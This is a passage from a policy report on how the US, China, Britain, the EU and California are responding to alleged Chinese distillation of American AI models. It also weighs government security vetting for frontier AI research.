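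| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Ban many Chinese models from the Defense Department | Proposed; not law |

The main trade restriction under discussion is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American exporters can't supply with controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had added no organisations to the list over distillation by mid-October. A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

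Two of the companies that Anthropic accuses were already on the US Entity List for other reasons, SenseTime since 2019 and Z.ai since January 2025. Z.ai still released a model good enough for many commercial coding tasks, and if Anthropic is right, both companies trained on Claude's answers despite being listed. Being on the list makes it harder for a company to buy chips, but training on Claude's answers mainly requires accounts that can access Claude.

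Blocking sanctions would be much harsher, because they would freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. Just Security warns that they would disrupt payments and hosting, and raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open models. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model, as Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. Within a week, China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported that US officials were considering sanctions.

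The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to identify the companies behind extraction attacks and the suppliers of their false accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, and officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to block their property. Carrying out the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

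The government would also have to assess how much each company's models depend on distillation, which the public evidence doesn't establish. The assessment would help it choose a proportionate penalty. But if the bill became law on the last day of 2026, the assessment would not be due until the end of June 2027, and by then the accused companies might have matched today's best models.

Just Security supports the president's discretion because a threat that he can withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to stop. But he might never act on the threat, and Just Security calls past American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property disappointing.

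The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, a week after its introduction. It also approved rewards for people who report breaches of export controls, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the text of the model theft bill to a larger bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

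In August, two senators introduced four bipartisan bills to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from spies, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The October bill on NIST guidance, also bipartisan, is the mildest of these measures. One of its sponsors argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

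Section 1651 would also ban models derived from Chinese ones, including by distillation, so an American company that trained its model on DeepSeek's answers could lose the Pentagon as a customer. Chinese companies would lose some business under the ban, but it wouldn't stop anyone from stealing from an American laboratory. By October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The December text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was still a bill.

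Some people close to the administration doubt that new penalties are urgent. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own technical defences could reduce the need for immediate government action.

### China's answer

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' advisory the day after they published it. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said American firms had distilled many Chinese models. The spokesperson said China would "surely take resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext, but the ministry didn't specify what they would be. In earlier trade disputes, China has restricted exports of rare earth metals, which electronics makers need.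 According to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026), the Foreign Ministry also dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears".

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but its statement doesn't address the false accounts and stolen payment cards that Anthropic alleges. An American company that trains on an openly released Chinese model usually has the developer's permission.

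According to China Daily, the ministry argued in July that Chinese models came out around the same time as leading American ones. This is a weak defence, since Chinese models have usually trailed by months.

The ministry also pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Sanctions would also hurt those start-ups, which gives China a better argument against sanctions than the timing of releases does.

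The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential work, or that the United States might detain executives to use in negotiations. A few weeks later, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

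In July 2023, China also widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security and interests, which could include a great deal of AI research. Travel limits may prevent some leaks at conferences, but they also give talented researchers a reason to leave for good while they still can.

### Security rules that already apply

Britain's National Security Act 2023 made it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power. The law matters to AI companies mainly because Google DeepMind is based in London.

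The European Union has gone further by regulating the companies themselves. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the infrastructure that runs them. This requirement also covers American companies that offer their models in Europe. "Adequate" is vague, but a voluntary code that accompanies the law calls for defenses against insiders as well as outside attackers.

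A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company with weak protections can comply by describing them accurately.

Military contractors have stricter obligations. Those handling sensitive but unclassified information generally have to meet 110 NIST requirements on matters such as access, logging and staff screening, and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The 2026 defence act became law on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, including protection against insiders and theft. A company can avoid these rules by turning down the contract.

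### Should the government guard frontier research?

Espionage scandals have strengthened the case for governments to do more. In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (2026), Ashley Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr want Congress to investigate whether other important companies are unknowingly at risk, and to push companies and agencies to improve their defences.

The government could extend its security rules for military contractors to frontier research that has nothing to do with the military. Independent assessors could then check companies' security claims, which the public now has to take on trust. The rules also make reporting compulsory, so OpenAI would have had to tell the government about its 2023 break-in. The 110 requirements in the rules would not keep out a leading intelligence agency, but NIST has published a tougher supplement for defending against such attackers.

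In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that only a government could protect superintelligence research from a determined foreign state. He expected the leading researchers to end up in a secure facility under government direction. RAND doubts that companies could reach its highest security level alone, which gives his argument about security some support. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop general AI.

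Research would slow down if everyone needed a security clearance. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. Companies could give new staff less sensitive work while they wait, but those staff couldn't work on the most secret projects until they were cleared.

A bigger problem for these proposals is that many researchers are foreign-born, and with rare exceptions, only US citizens can get clearances. The research group MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that about 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but having relatives abroad can make a clearance harder to get.

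People excluded by security rules can take their skills elsewhere. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. Five years later the United States let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

Clearances would also give officials power over whom a company employs and a reason to demand access to its unreleased models. Officials could use that power in an unrelated dispute. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic would have been in a weaker position if the Pentagon had also controlled its researchers' clearances.

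In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a secret government AI project could alarm China enough to provoke sabotage. Ordinary security rules are less likely to have that effect, because they don't put the research under military command.

Vetting rules could also apply only to people with access to the model weights. If a company kept that group small, a government could vet everyone in it without clearing the whole research staff. This would not protect research know-how, which many more people need to share.
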